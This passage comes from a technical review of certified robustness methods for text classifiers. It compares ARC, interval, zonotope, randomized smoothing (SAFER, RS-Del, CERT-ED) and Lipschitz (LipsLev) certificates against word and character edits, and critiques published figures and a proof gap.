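The 55.4% for duplications with synonyms is too low. After correcting the duplication code, Zhang reports 58.7% for the same network. The correction raised the figures for ordinary training and random edits by only 0.1 points each.

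ARC can certify almost nothing about a network that was not trained against its bound. The HotFlip-trained network for deletions and duplications is robust on 68.7% of the sentences, but ARC proves robustness for none of them. Compared with HotFlip training, ARC training raised exhaustive accuracy by 2.4, 2.0 and 5.9 points in the three settings and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5, 2.3 and 1.8 points. In the two settings with synonyms, the gain in robustness is about as large as the loss in accuracy, so the main benefit is the proof. The tables don't include the spread between training runs, so the smaller differences could be partly chance.

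### Other networks and the film-review rules

The next table shows how the results carry over to Bi-LSTMs, Tree-LSTMs and the film-review specification. The three middle columns give exhaustive accuracy after different kinds of training, and the last gives the certified accuracy of the ARC-trained network.

| Network | Rules | Ordinary training | HotFlip training | ARC training | Certified, ARC training |
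|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | delete, synonym | 68.0 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| Bi-LSTM | duplicate, synonym | 56.1 | 55.5 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| Bi-LSTM | delete, duplicate | 65.5 | 55.7 | 71.8 | 66.2 |
| Tree-LSTM | delete, synonym | 33.8 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 30.9 |
| Tree-LSTM | duplicate, synonym | 17.9 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 17.1 |
| Tree-LSTM | delete, duplicate | 25.7 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 |
| LSTM | film-review rules | 71.0 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 74.2 |

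One Bi-LSTM trained with HotFlip has an exhaustive accuracy of 55.7% on deletions with duplications, almost ten points lower than with ordinary training, but its HotFlip accuracy is 79.1%. The network learned to withstand the attack it was trained on but became more vulnerable to the other permitted edits.

Tree-LSTMs gained the most real robustness from ARC, 14.0 points on average over ordinary training, but their bounds are the loosest. ARC proves about three quarters of their robust cases for deletions with synonyms and less than half in the other two settings, compared with about nine tenths for LSTMs and Bi-LSTMs. A likely cause is the bound's small weight in training, about a tenth of that used for the other networks. Dividing the budgets between branches also adds joins at every node. Long chains of computation cannot explain the difference, because the path from a word to the root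 of a tree is never longer than the sentence. The five-label task is also hard, and an ordinarily trained Tree-LSTM classifies only 50.3% of the unedited sentences correctly.

Networks are uncertifiable without certified training, except under the film-review specification. There, ARC certifies 21.0% of the test set for an ordinarily trained LSTM, 30.5% after training on random edits and 34.5% after HotFlip training. This is probably because the four review rules match only certain phrases and punctuation marks, so a sentence with none of them can be edited only by the two synonym substitutions.

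### Larger budgets than in training

To test the bounds on larger perturbation spaces, Zhang and colleagues took the LSTM trained for two duplications and two synonym substitutions and changed both budgets together.

| δ for each rule | HotFlip accuracy, % | Exhaustive accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 63.7 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 49.5 |
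| 4 | 67.9 | not computed | 45.0 |
| 5 | 67.6 | not computed | 41.7 |

As δ grows, certified accuracy falls faster than exhaustive accuracy. The gap between them, which consists of robust sentences that ARC fails to certify, widens from 3.6 percentage points at δ = 1 to 12.4 at δ = 3. These figures come from the older duplication code, and the corrected version would probably certify somewhat more at δ = 2 and above. At δ = 5, robust accuracy lies between 41.7% and 61.9%. The upper limit is the exhaustive accuracy at δ = 3, which a larger budget cannot raise. HotFlip gives a looser upper limit of 67.6%.

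ARC took 3.6 minutes on average to process the test set of 1,821 sentences on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017, or about 0.12 seconds per sentence. Enumerating the roughly 10¹⁰ strings in the largest perturbation space at δ = 5 would take over 11 days at 10,000 strings a second.

### ARC against other training methods

The ARC-trained LSTMs have higher exhaustive accuracy than the convolutional networks trained with A3T(HotFlip), 77.0% against 70.2% for deletions with synonyms and 64.0% against 57.7% for duplications with synonyms. Some of this lead comes from the architecture, since the LSTM is already ahead by 4.5 points on deletions and 7.2 on duplications after ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training of the same network, ARC added more than A3T(HotFlip) on deletions (8.1 points against 5.8) but slightly less on duplications (8.9 against 9.8).

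Zhang and colleagues compared ARC, on Bi-LSTMs for IMDB, with two of several older methods that handle only word substitution: the interval training of Jia and colleagues, and ASCC (Dong and colleagues, 2021). ASCC draws a convex hull around the substitutes and searches it with gradients for a damaging point. The search may miss the worst point, so ASCC gives no certificate. Zhang and colleagues used ARC to compute all the certified accuracies below.

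| Training | Synonym budget | Ordinary accuracy, % | Exhaustive accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 1 | 76.8 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| ASCC | 1 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 1 | 87.7 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| Jia and colleagues | 2 | 76.8 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| ASCC | 2 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 2 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 71.0 |

The comparison favours ARC because it trained a separate network for each budget. The other two methods trained one network to withstand any number of substitutions, a stricter requirement that lowers ordinary accuracy. When the budget rose from one substitution to two, exhaustive accuracy fell by 4.4 points for the ARC networks and by 0.7 for the ASCC network. ASCC is already ahead at a budget of two, and its lead might grow with larger budgets, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

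On SST2 with up to three synonym substitutions, an ARC-trained LSTM has an exhaustive accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 76.5% for the convolutional network of Huang and colleagues. (The paper and the thesis both give the difference as 3.4 points, but it is 1.4 according to the figures they report.) The certified accuracies are much further apart, at 73.3% and 44.5%. The two networks are almost equally robust, but much less of that robustness can be proved with the dilated hull than with ARC's table.

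### Bounding only some of the rules

Zhang and colleagues also tested A3T on two specifications with ARC in place of the dilated hull. The table uses the corrected figures from Zhang.

| Rules | Bounded during training | Ordinary accuracy, % | Exhaustive accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete, synonym | deletions | 83.2 | 68.6 | 15.1 |
| delete, synonym | synonyms | 81.4 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
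| delete, synonym | both | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| duplicate, synonym | duplications | 82.6 | 66.7 | 16.8 |
| duplicate, synonym | synonyms | 83.0 | 65.4 | 54.2 |
| duplicate, synonym | both | 80.2 | 64.0 | 58.7 |

Most of the certified accuracy comes from bounding the synonyms during training. If training uses synonyms one at a time instead, the network is never trained on the whole box around them, and the verifier later computes wide intervals from that box. Deletions and duplications add no such boxes, so a network trained on individual examples of them is still fairly easy to certify.

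For duplications, the network trained against bounds on duplications alone was more robust than the one trained against bounds on both rules. Its exhaustive accuracy was 66.7%, 2.7 points higher, and its ordinary accuracy was 2.4 points higher. The ranking was the same at budgets of one and three. Bounding duplications alone is therefore the better choice for a user who only wants a robust classifier, but a user who needs certificates is better off bounding both rules. For deletions, bounding both rules gave the best exhaustive accuracy as well as the best certified accuracy.

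### How intervals widen in a recurrent network

The specification with deletions and duplications has no synonyms, so the network processes the exact embedding of every word, and all the uncertainty comes from the state. For the ordinarily trained LSTM, ARC still proves only 1.2% when the true figure is 65.2%. Joining states and passing the resulting box through the LSTM is therefore enough to make the bounds very loose, even without boxes around words.

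Joins loosen the products in the gates, but later steps can also widen a joined box when they do nothing but add and subtract. Take a toy network whose state is two numbers, a and b, which it updates at each word by

new a = 0.7(a + b), new b = 0.7(a − b).

After two steps, a becomes 0.7(0.7(a + b) + 0.7(a − b)) = 0.98a, because the two terms in b cancel. Similarly, b becomes 0.98b. Any difference between two states therefore shrinks by 2% every two words. Interval arithmetic does not capture this cancellation. If a and b each lie within 0.1 of zero, it gives a range of ±0.14 after one step and ±0.196 after two, so the width almost doubles every two words.

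| Steps | True range of a | Interval bound on a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |
| 2 | ±0.098 | ±0.196 |
| 10 | ±0.090 | ±2.9 |
| 30 | ±0.074 | ±2,420 |

In a real LSTM, the hidden state stays between −1 and 1, so the intervals stop growing once they span that range. But an interval that wide doesn't narrow down the state's value.

Certified training prevents the growth by changing the weights. In the toy network, the sizes of the weights in each update add up to 1.4. If they added up to less than one, the intervals would shrink with every word. Such a network can do less with its state, which may be one reason certified training lowers ordinary accuracy.

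On the ARC-trained LSTMs, a perfect verifier would certify only 4.5, 5.3 and 5.2 points more than ARC in the three main settings, with the corrected figure for duplications. A better verifier could certify far more than ARC on networks trained in other ways and at larger edit budgets.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope avoids this growth because it represents every number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the toy network, with unknowns e₁ and e₂, the starting values are a = 0.1e₁ and b = 0.1e₂. After one step, a = 0.07e₁ + 0.07e₂ and b = 0.07e₁ − 0.07e₂. After the second, the e₂ terms in a cancel, leaving a = 0.098e₁, which is exact.

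Zonotopes also give a tighter bound in the earlier gate example, where the pairs (0.2, 1.0) and (0.8, 0.25) gave the interval product [0.05, 0.8]. The smallest zonotope containing both pairs is the line segment between them, (0.5 − 0.3e, 0.625 + 0.375e), where e ranges from −1 to 1. The product is 0.3125 − 0.1125e², so it lies between 0.2 and 0.3125. The usual rule for multiplying zonotopes lets e² range from −1 to 1 and gives [0.2, 0.425], which is about a third as wide as the interval result. With more than two states, there is often no single smallest zonotope containing them, so a zonotope version of ARC would need an approximate join, which would lose some precision.

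ARC has to track a growing number of unknowns, because each nonlinear operation adds one for every coordinate to cover the error of approximating a curve by straight lines. An LSTM step multiplies three pairs of vectors. If each product adds 100 unknowns, a 30-word sentence ends with 9,000. Each unknown has a coefficient for each of the 200 numbers in the state of ARC's LSTMs, which makes 1.8 million coefficients in total. A box needs only 400 interval ends for the same state.

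Cert-RNN, a verifier for recurrent networks, uses zonotopes. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) tightened its bounds by intersecting each zonotope with a box. For example, tanh lies between 0 and 0.96 for inputs from 0 to 2. A zonotope encloses the curve between two parallel lines, and the upper line reaches 1.25 at the right-hand end. The box removes the values outside tanh's actual range. For an LSTM with 32 numbers in its hidden state, trained on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the intersection raised certified accuracy from 6.8% to 14.8% with almost no change in running time. For a GRU of the same size, which is a simpler recurrent network, the gain was less than half a percentage point.

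Verification with these shapes is fast enough, at about 74 seconds for the roughly 4,800 test reviews, but training is slow. For the 32-number LSTM, one pass through the Rotten Tomatoes training set took 9 seconds with ordinary training, 58 minutes with RNN-Guard and four hours with Cert-RNN. On the larger Yelp dataset, RNN-Guard needed almost 13 hours per pass. Cert-RNN ran out of time or memory while training the 64-number LSTM. By comparison, interval training took Jia and colleagues two to four times as long as ordinary training.

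POPQORN, a verifier from 2019, bounds the gates of recurrent networks by linear functions. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ARC on the first 100 examples of SST2, allowing up to three synonym substitutions.

| | ARC | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, ARC-trained network | 67% | 22% |
| Certified, ordinarily trained network | 5% | 28% |
| Crashes, ARC-trained network | none reported | 45% |
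| Crashes, ordinarily trained network | none reported | 1% |
| Time per example | 0.17 seconds | 12.7 minutes |

On the ordinarily trained network, POPQORN's tighter bounds certified more than five times as many examples as ARC, even though POPQORN had to cover more than the synonyms themselves. It accepts only a ball around each word's embedding, so Zhang and colleagues set the ball's radius to the distance to the farthest synonym. The ball extends that far in every direction, so it also contains many vectors that are nowhere near a synonym.

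POPQORN may have done badly on the ARC-trained network because that network was trained to be robust to boxes around synonyms, which cover far less than the balls. Even if POPQORN had certified every example on which it crashed, it would only have tied with ARC. At 12.7 minutes per example, the whole test set would take POPQORN 16 days.

### One word at a time

The strength of a certificate also depends on how many words can change together. Zhang, Du and colleagues criticise POPQORN and Cert-RNN for considering attacks on only one word at a time. Suppose the correct logit leads by 1.0 and changing any single word can reduce the lead by at most 0.6. A verifier that checks the words separately will certify each change. But if the effects of two changes add up, they can reduce the lead by 1.2 and change the label.

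The criticism does not apply to ARC, whose certificates cover every combination of edits within the budgets. It is relevant to the comparison with POPQORN, because Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their balls allowed one word to change at a time or several together. If only one word could change at a time, POPQORN solved an easier problem than ARC, and its 28% overstates what it could prove for three substitutions.

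By contrast, RNN-Guard sets no edit budget and lets noise affect every word at once. Its inputs have a fixed length, so it doesn't cover insertions or deletions. The paper presents RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against changes to several words, although in 2019 Jia and colleagues had certified LSTMs with every word free to change, but only to listed synonyms and not under arbitrary noise.

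The results below are for a 32-dimensional LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes, with noise of up to 0.03 in every embedding coordinate. Attack accuracy is the share of test reviews on which a gradient-based attack failed.

| Training | Certified accuracy, % | Attack accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 44.7 |
| POPQORN, adapted for training | 1.0 | 38.9 |
| Cert-RNN | 0.7 | 36.2 |
| RNN-Guard | 65.3 | 67.6 |

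Zhang, Du and colleagues conclude from the low certified accuracies that the older methods leave networks without robustness to such attacks. These bounds alone cannot show this, because the ARC experiments show that a network can be robust on two thirds of a test set and have almost no certificates. The attack results are better evidence, since training with either of the older methods left the network easier to attack than ordinary training did.

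### Longer inputs

In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) certify networks that read text in photographs, such as shop signs, when every pixel may change slightly. Their polyhedral method traces linear bounds back to the input and is generally more precise than intervals or zonotopes. They also measure what happens to tight bounds as an LSTM runs for longer.

Two of the three networks use LSTMs to process the image from one side to the other and output characters one at a time. The third is a Vision Transformer, which predicts all the characters in parallel. The table shows, for an easier and a harder dataset, the share of the first 200 correctly read images that the method could certify against pixel noise of up to 0.005.

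| Network | IIIT5K, % | IC15, % | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM layer | 48.5 | 18.0 | 49 seconds |
| Two LSTM layers | 39.0 | 11.0 | 92 seconds |
| Vision Transformer | 57.5 | 41.0 | 14 seconds |

For both LSTM networks, the certified share dropped sharply once the predicted text was longer than nine characters. The network with two LSTM layers did poorly from eleven characters on, while the Vision Transformer declined much less. In the network with one LSTM layer, the verifier also ruled out fewer wrong characters the further it moved along the image. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the gate products and to how verifiers unroll an LSTM into one deep network, which makes errors compound at each step. They consider large text readers with several bidirectional LSTM layers extremely hard, and perhaps infeasible, to certify with current methods.

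The verifier can also tighten its bounds on attention with little extra computation. Softmax weights must add up to one, so it can rewrite the weight with the loosest bounds as one minus the sum of the others. For the two networks that use softmax, this raised the certified share on every dataset and never lowered it.

Shao and colleagues trained their text readers against attacks rather than against the bounds, and noise affected the whole image, so a film-review classifier need not be as fragile. In ARC's experiments on IMDB, reviews run to hundreds of words, but only one or two words change and training keeps the intervals narrow. The gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy was 4.8 points for one substitution and 7.2 for two. Long inputs alone do not prevent tight bounds, at least for substitutions. For deletions and duplications, the evidence comes only from single sentences.

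### Characters remain uncertified

All of ARC's certified results concern edits to whole words. Character insertions, deletions and swaps appear only in the A3T experiments, which have no certificates. Zhang wrote in a 2024 thesis that ARC "can also be extended to character-level", but reported no such experiment there. Certificates based on edit distance, such as those of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, take a different approach.

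ARC's recurrence applies equally to words and characters. A 30-word sentence has roughly 160 characters, so the state table would have about five times as many rows. At the speed of the word-level experiments, each sentence would still take less than a second.

Loss of precision is the greater risk. The same sentence takes five times as many steps, and each step can widen the intervals. The IMDB results suggest that training can control this over hundreds of steps, but those networks could give synonyms similar embeddings with little loss. A network that gave every pair of neighbouring keys the same embedding could not tell letters apart, because a chain of neighbours connects all the keys.

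Among character edits, only substituting or inserting a neighbouring key requires a box around several letters. A deletion adds no symbol, and a swap adds two known letters in a known order. Character deletions and swaps would therefore resemble the specification with word deletions and duplications, where every input is exact and only the state is uncertain. ARC-trained LSTMs reached 69.4% certified accuracy in that setting, so these two edits are the most promising place to start.

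## Smoothing and Lipschitz certificates for insertions and deletions

ARC follows a set of strings through the network, so every new architecture needs its own bounds. Randomized smoothing avoids this because it uses only the classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text. A Lipschitz bound still depends on the architecture, but it is a single number for the whole network that limits how much one edit can change the scores.

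### A vote over altered copies

Smoothing uses a base classifier and a random procedure that alters a text. The vote share of a label is the probability that the base classifier assigns that label to an altered copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share. Two texts that differ by a few edits produce similar collections of altered copies, so their vote shares are similar. If the winning label leads by a large enough margin on the original text, it must also win on every text within a few edits.

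Computing a vote share exactly would require running the classifier on every possible copy. The verifier instead samples a few thousand copies and computes a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share. The certificate can therefore be wrong, with a small probability that the user sets in advance.

SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies smoothing to synonym substitution. Zhang and colleagues ran SAFER and ARC on the same Bi-LSTMs for IMDB, with SAFER's synonym lists and a 1% significance level.

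| Training | Synonym budget | Certified by ARC, % | Certified by SAFER, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits added to the data | 1 | 0.2 | 90.0 |
| Random edits added to the data | 2 | 0.1 | 89.7 |
| ARC | 1 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| ARC | 2 | 79.6 | 86.7 |

SAFER's 86.7% and ARC's 79.6% measure different things. ARC certifies the network itself, while SAFER certifies the vote, which is a different classifier and needs many runs to produce an answer. ARC's certificates also always hold, whereas SAFER could be expected to give a false certificate for up to 1% of inputs.

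For someone willing to accept those terms, the 7.1-point gap understates SAFER's advantage. SAFER does not need tight intervals, so it can use the network trained on random edits, where it certifies 89.7% and ARC certifies almost nothing. But SAFER covers only substitutions, and Zhang and colleagues leave extending it to other rules for future work.

### Why deleting words protects against inserting them

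*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each symbol of a text independently with probability p. This protects against insertions and substitutions as well as deletions.

Suppose an attacker inserts one word. The random procedure deletes that word with probability p, and when it does, the remaining text has the same distribution as an altered copy of the original. So if the correct label's share was μ, its new share is at least pμ. Similar arguments work for the other edits.

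| Attacker's edit | Lower bound on the new share | For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | pμ | 0.855 |
| Delete a word | 1 − (1 − μ)/p | 0.944 |
| Substitute a word | μ − (1 − p) | 0.850 |

If the edit substitutes a word, the altered copies of the two texts differ only when the procedure keeps the substituted word, which happens with probability 1 − p. If the edit deletes a word, the original text's altered copies include those of the edited text whenever the procedure deletes the same word.

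The proof for several edits uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts, the longest string that one can obtain from both by deleting symbols. For a attacker's deletions, b substitutions and c insertions, the new share is at least

p^(c − a) · (μ − 1 + p^(a + b)).

Substitutions lower the bound the most, so the worst-case bound for r edits of any kind is μ − 1 + p^r. The certificate holds while this bound exceeds one half. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the bound is 0.540 for five edits and 0.481 for six, so the certified radius is five.

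Even when the vote is unanimous, the certified radius r is limited because p^r must exceed one half, where p is the deletion rate. The limit is 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90%, 13 at 95% and 138 at 99.5%, whatever the length of the text. Certifying more edits requires deleting more of the text, which may make the classifier less accurate.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, improved the bound for tasks with more than two labels by also estimating the runner-up's share μ′. The radius becomes the largest r for which

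p^r ≥ (2 + μ′ − μ)/2.

For example, if one label has 60% of the vote and two others have 20% each, then at p = 0.9 the older condition gives a radius of 1 and the new condition gives a radius of 2.

### Using the vote for a list of rules

These certificates cover every text within a given edit distance, a set that is hard to write as rules. It is easier to bound a rule-based specification by an edit distance. For example, two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions amount to at most four edits, so a certificate of radius four covers a specification that allows them.

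At p = 0.9, certifying a radius of four requires a vote share of at least 0.844. The formula with separate counts lowers this to 0.749 for a = b = 2 and c = 0. A label with 80% of the vote would therefore be certified under the specification but not against every set of four edits.

The bound for swapping two neighbouring words is the same as for one substitution, even though a swap has an edit distance of two, because deleting either of the swapped words from both texts makes them equal.

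The difference is largest for an attacker who can only delete. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the vote withstands 37 deletions but only six edits of any kind, since a classifier trained to work from a tenth of the words hardly misses a few more. (In both papers' tables of radii, the edits lead from the altered text back to the original, so this case appears in the row for insertions.)

### Malware, spam and film reviews

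*RS-Del* tests the method on malware detection, where the symbols are the bytes of a program and the base classifier is MalConv, a convolutional network. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. Even a unanimous vote could certify only 138 bytes at that rate, so the deletion rate, rather than disagreement among the copies, limited the radius for a typical file. Raising the deletion rate to 99.9% increased the median radius to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%.

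The smoothed classifier can also favour one label. Huang, Marchant and colleagues moved the decision threshold, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. The radius for harmless files matters less, because an attacker gains little by making a harmless program look dangerous.

For text, *CERT-ED* uses RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, as the base classifier and fine-tunes it on texts with random deletions. Each input takes 1,000 runs for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate, at 95% confidence. The edits are to whole words.

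| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate, % | Accuracy without smoothing, % | Accuracy with smoothing, % | Median radius, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics | 38 | 80 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 231 | 90 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin, spam | 228 | 90 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 90 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 95 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

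The median radius is three times as large for spam messages as for film reviews, though the two have about the same length here. Signs of spam tend to recur throughout a message, while the sentiment of a review can depend on a few words, which 90% deletion usually removes. Single sentences would be even harder to certify, because at that deletion rate a 20-word sentence keeps two words on average, and about one copy in eight is empty.

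A radius of one around "a good film" includes "a bad film", which should have a different label. In a long spam message, changing two or three words seldom alters the correct label, so the guarantee makes more sense.

Smoothing can handle RoBERTa, which is far larger than any network that ARC or ARC-Tran has certified, because the proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internals. Smoothing also helped against attacks that exceed the certified radius. TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, reduced the ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB to 8.0% and the smoothed classifier's to 54.0%.

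### How far one edit can move the scores

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, bounds the network itself. It finds a number G such that one character edit changes the margin (the correct label's logit minus another label's) by at most G. A margin of g therefore cannot disappear in fewer than g/G edits. For example, if G is 1 and the smallest margin is 2.4, two edits cannot change the predicted label. The verifier computes G once for the network, so each certificate takes a single run of the network.

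The network must consist of convolutional layers with ReLUs, a sum over all positions and a final weighted sum. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. To compare the layers' outputs for texts of different lengths, they use the ERP distance, an edit distance for sequences of vectors. Deleting a vector adds its norm to the total, and replacing it adds its distance to the new vector. For example, comparing (1, 2, 3, 4) with (2, 3, 4) position by position gives a total difference of 7, counting the missing last entry as zero. The ERP distance is only 1, because deleting the first number makes the sequences match.

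For one convolutional layer, the result is

G = ‖w_y − w_y′‖ · M(K) · M(E).

The first factor is the size of the difference between the final weights for the two labels. M(K) is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights over all positions in its window, because one changed vector appears in a different window for each position. M(E) is the largest distance that one character edit can cause between two rows of embeddings.

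Ordinary training makes G very large, up to 2,850 on SST-2. LipsLev divides each layer by its own bound during training, which keeps G at one or below. This restricts the network so severely that accuracy on SST-2 validation sentences fell from 86–89% to 63–67%. Always predicting the more common label would score about 56%. Adding more layers lowered both ordinary and verified accuracy.

### A gap in the proof for insertions

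The formula for G holds for substitutions but not, in general, for insertions and deletions. The proof assumes that the ERP distance grows by at most a factor of M(K) when both rows pass through a filter. But inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the ERP distance, even though it separates neighbouring vectors and so changes the contents of the filter's windows.

For example, suppose a small network embeds the letters a and b as 1 and −1. Its filter is six letters wide and adds the first and last numbers in its window. The margin is the sum of the filter's outputs after ReLU. Then M(K) = 2, M(E) = 2 and the final factor is 1, so G = 4.

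| Text | Sum from windows inside the text | Sum from windows at the edges | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ababababab | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ababaababab | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Inserting one letter changes the margin by 6, although G allows a change of only 4. In the first text, letters five places apart always differ and cancel. The inserted a makes them equal in every window that spans the insertion.

For a network with one convolutional layer, multiplying G by the window width restores soundness, because the old and new windows can be paired so that an insertion or deletion changes at most that many outputs, each by no more than M(K) · M(E). This crude repair can greatly reduce verified accuracy. On the Fake-News dataset, where the windows are ten characters wide, one of the LipsLev networks had a verified accuracy of 88.9% for one edit and 4.3% for ten. With G ten times as large, the figure for one edit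 would be 4.3%. A more careful calculation would probably reduce it less.

The published results below use the original G. For each dataset, the table shows the version of the network with the highest accuracy verified by LipsLev at one edit.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, % | Enumeration, one edit, % | Intervals, one edit, % | LipsLev, one edit, % | LipsLev, two edits, % | Time per text, enumeration / LipsLev |
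|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 29 s / 9.7 ms |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 s / 2.2 ms |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 979 s / 14 ms |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 130 s / 4.7 ms |

LipsLev never verified more than enumeration found to be robust, so these figures show no false certificates, but they cannot rule them out. Enumeration was too slow at two edits. Across all the networks, LipsLev was roughly 900 to 165,000 times faster than enumeration or intervals. This is three to five orders of magnitude, not the four to seven that the paper claims.

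### The case against intervals

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that interval bounds need inputs of fixed length and so cannot handle insertions or deletions. They wrongly list ARC among the methods limited to replacements. The objection does apply to the dilated hull, the interval method in their experiments. To adapt it, they ran the first part of the network on every string one edit away, up to 85,686 strings for one AG News item, and bounded the outputs with a box. The adapted method takes about as long as enumeration and proves less.

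The comparison also favours LipsLev because all the networks were trained for the Lipschitz bound. Training against intervals was impractical with so many strings. Even so, intervals verified almost twice as many IMDB reviews as LipsLev.

Smoothing was at a similar disadvantage when Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran RS-Del on the same networks. It usually works poorly unless the base classifier has been trained on altered copies, as RoBERTa was in *CERT-ED*. On AG News, RS-Del verified at most 4.6% for one edit, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev, but it did better than LipsLev on SST-2.

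### Choosing between the methods

The largest results in the table come from different datasets and count different things, so they show what each method has achieved but cannot be used to rank the methods.

| | ARC | SAFER | Random deletion | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | deterministic | statistical | statistical | deterministic, but G needs repair for insertions and deletions |
| Edits | the user's rules and budgets | listed synonyms | any edits up to a fixed distance | any character edits up to a fixed distance |
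| Networks | LSTMs and variants; one-layer transformers with ARC-Tran | any | any, with training on deleted text | convolutional |
| Cost per input | about 0.12 seconds on SST2 | thousands of runs | about 5,000 runs | one run |
| Largest perturbation certified | five duplications with five synonyms, for 41.7% of SST2 | two synonyms, for 89.7% of IMDB, in the test against ARC | median of 8 words on SatNews; 688 bytes for malware, at reduced accuracy | ten characters, for 4.3% of Fake-News, with the unrepaired G |

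ARC suits a user who can specify which edits are harmless, needs a proof with no chance of error, and can train a small recurrent network. It is also the safer choice for single sentences, where random deletion leaves too little text to classify.

Random deletion is better for long documents and large transformers, especially when an attacker can insert arbitrary words. SAFER is enough if the only concern is synonym substitution. Both run the classifier many times for every prediction, which may be acceptable for screening suspicious files but not for classifying every message on a busy platform.

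LipsLev is a good choice when speed matters most and a convolutional network is accurate enough. Its guarantee is currently sound only for character substitutions, unless the user enlarges G, which greatly reduces the number of certificates.
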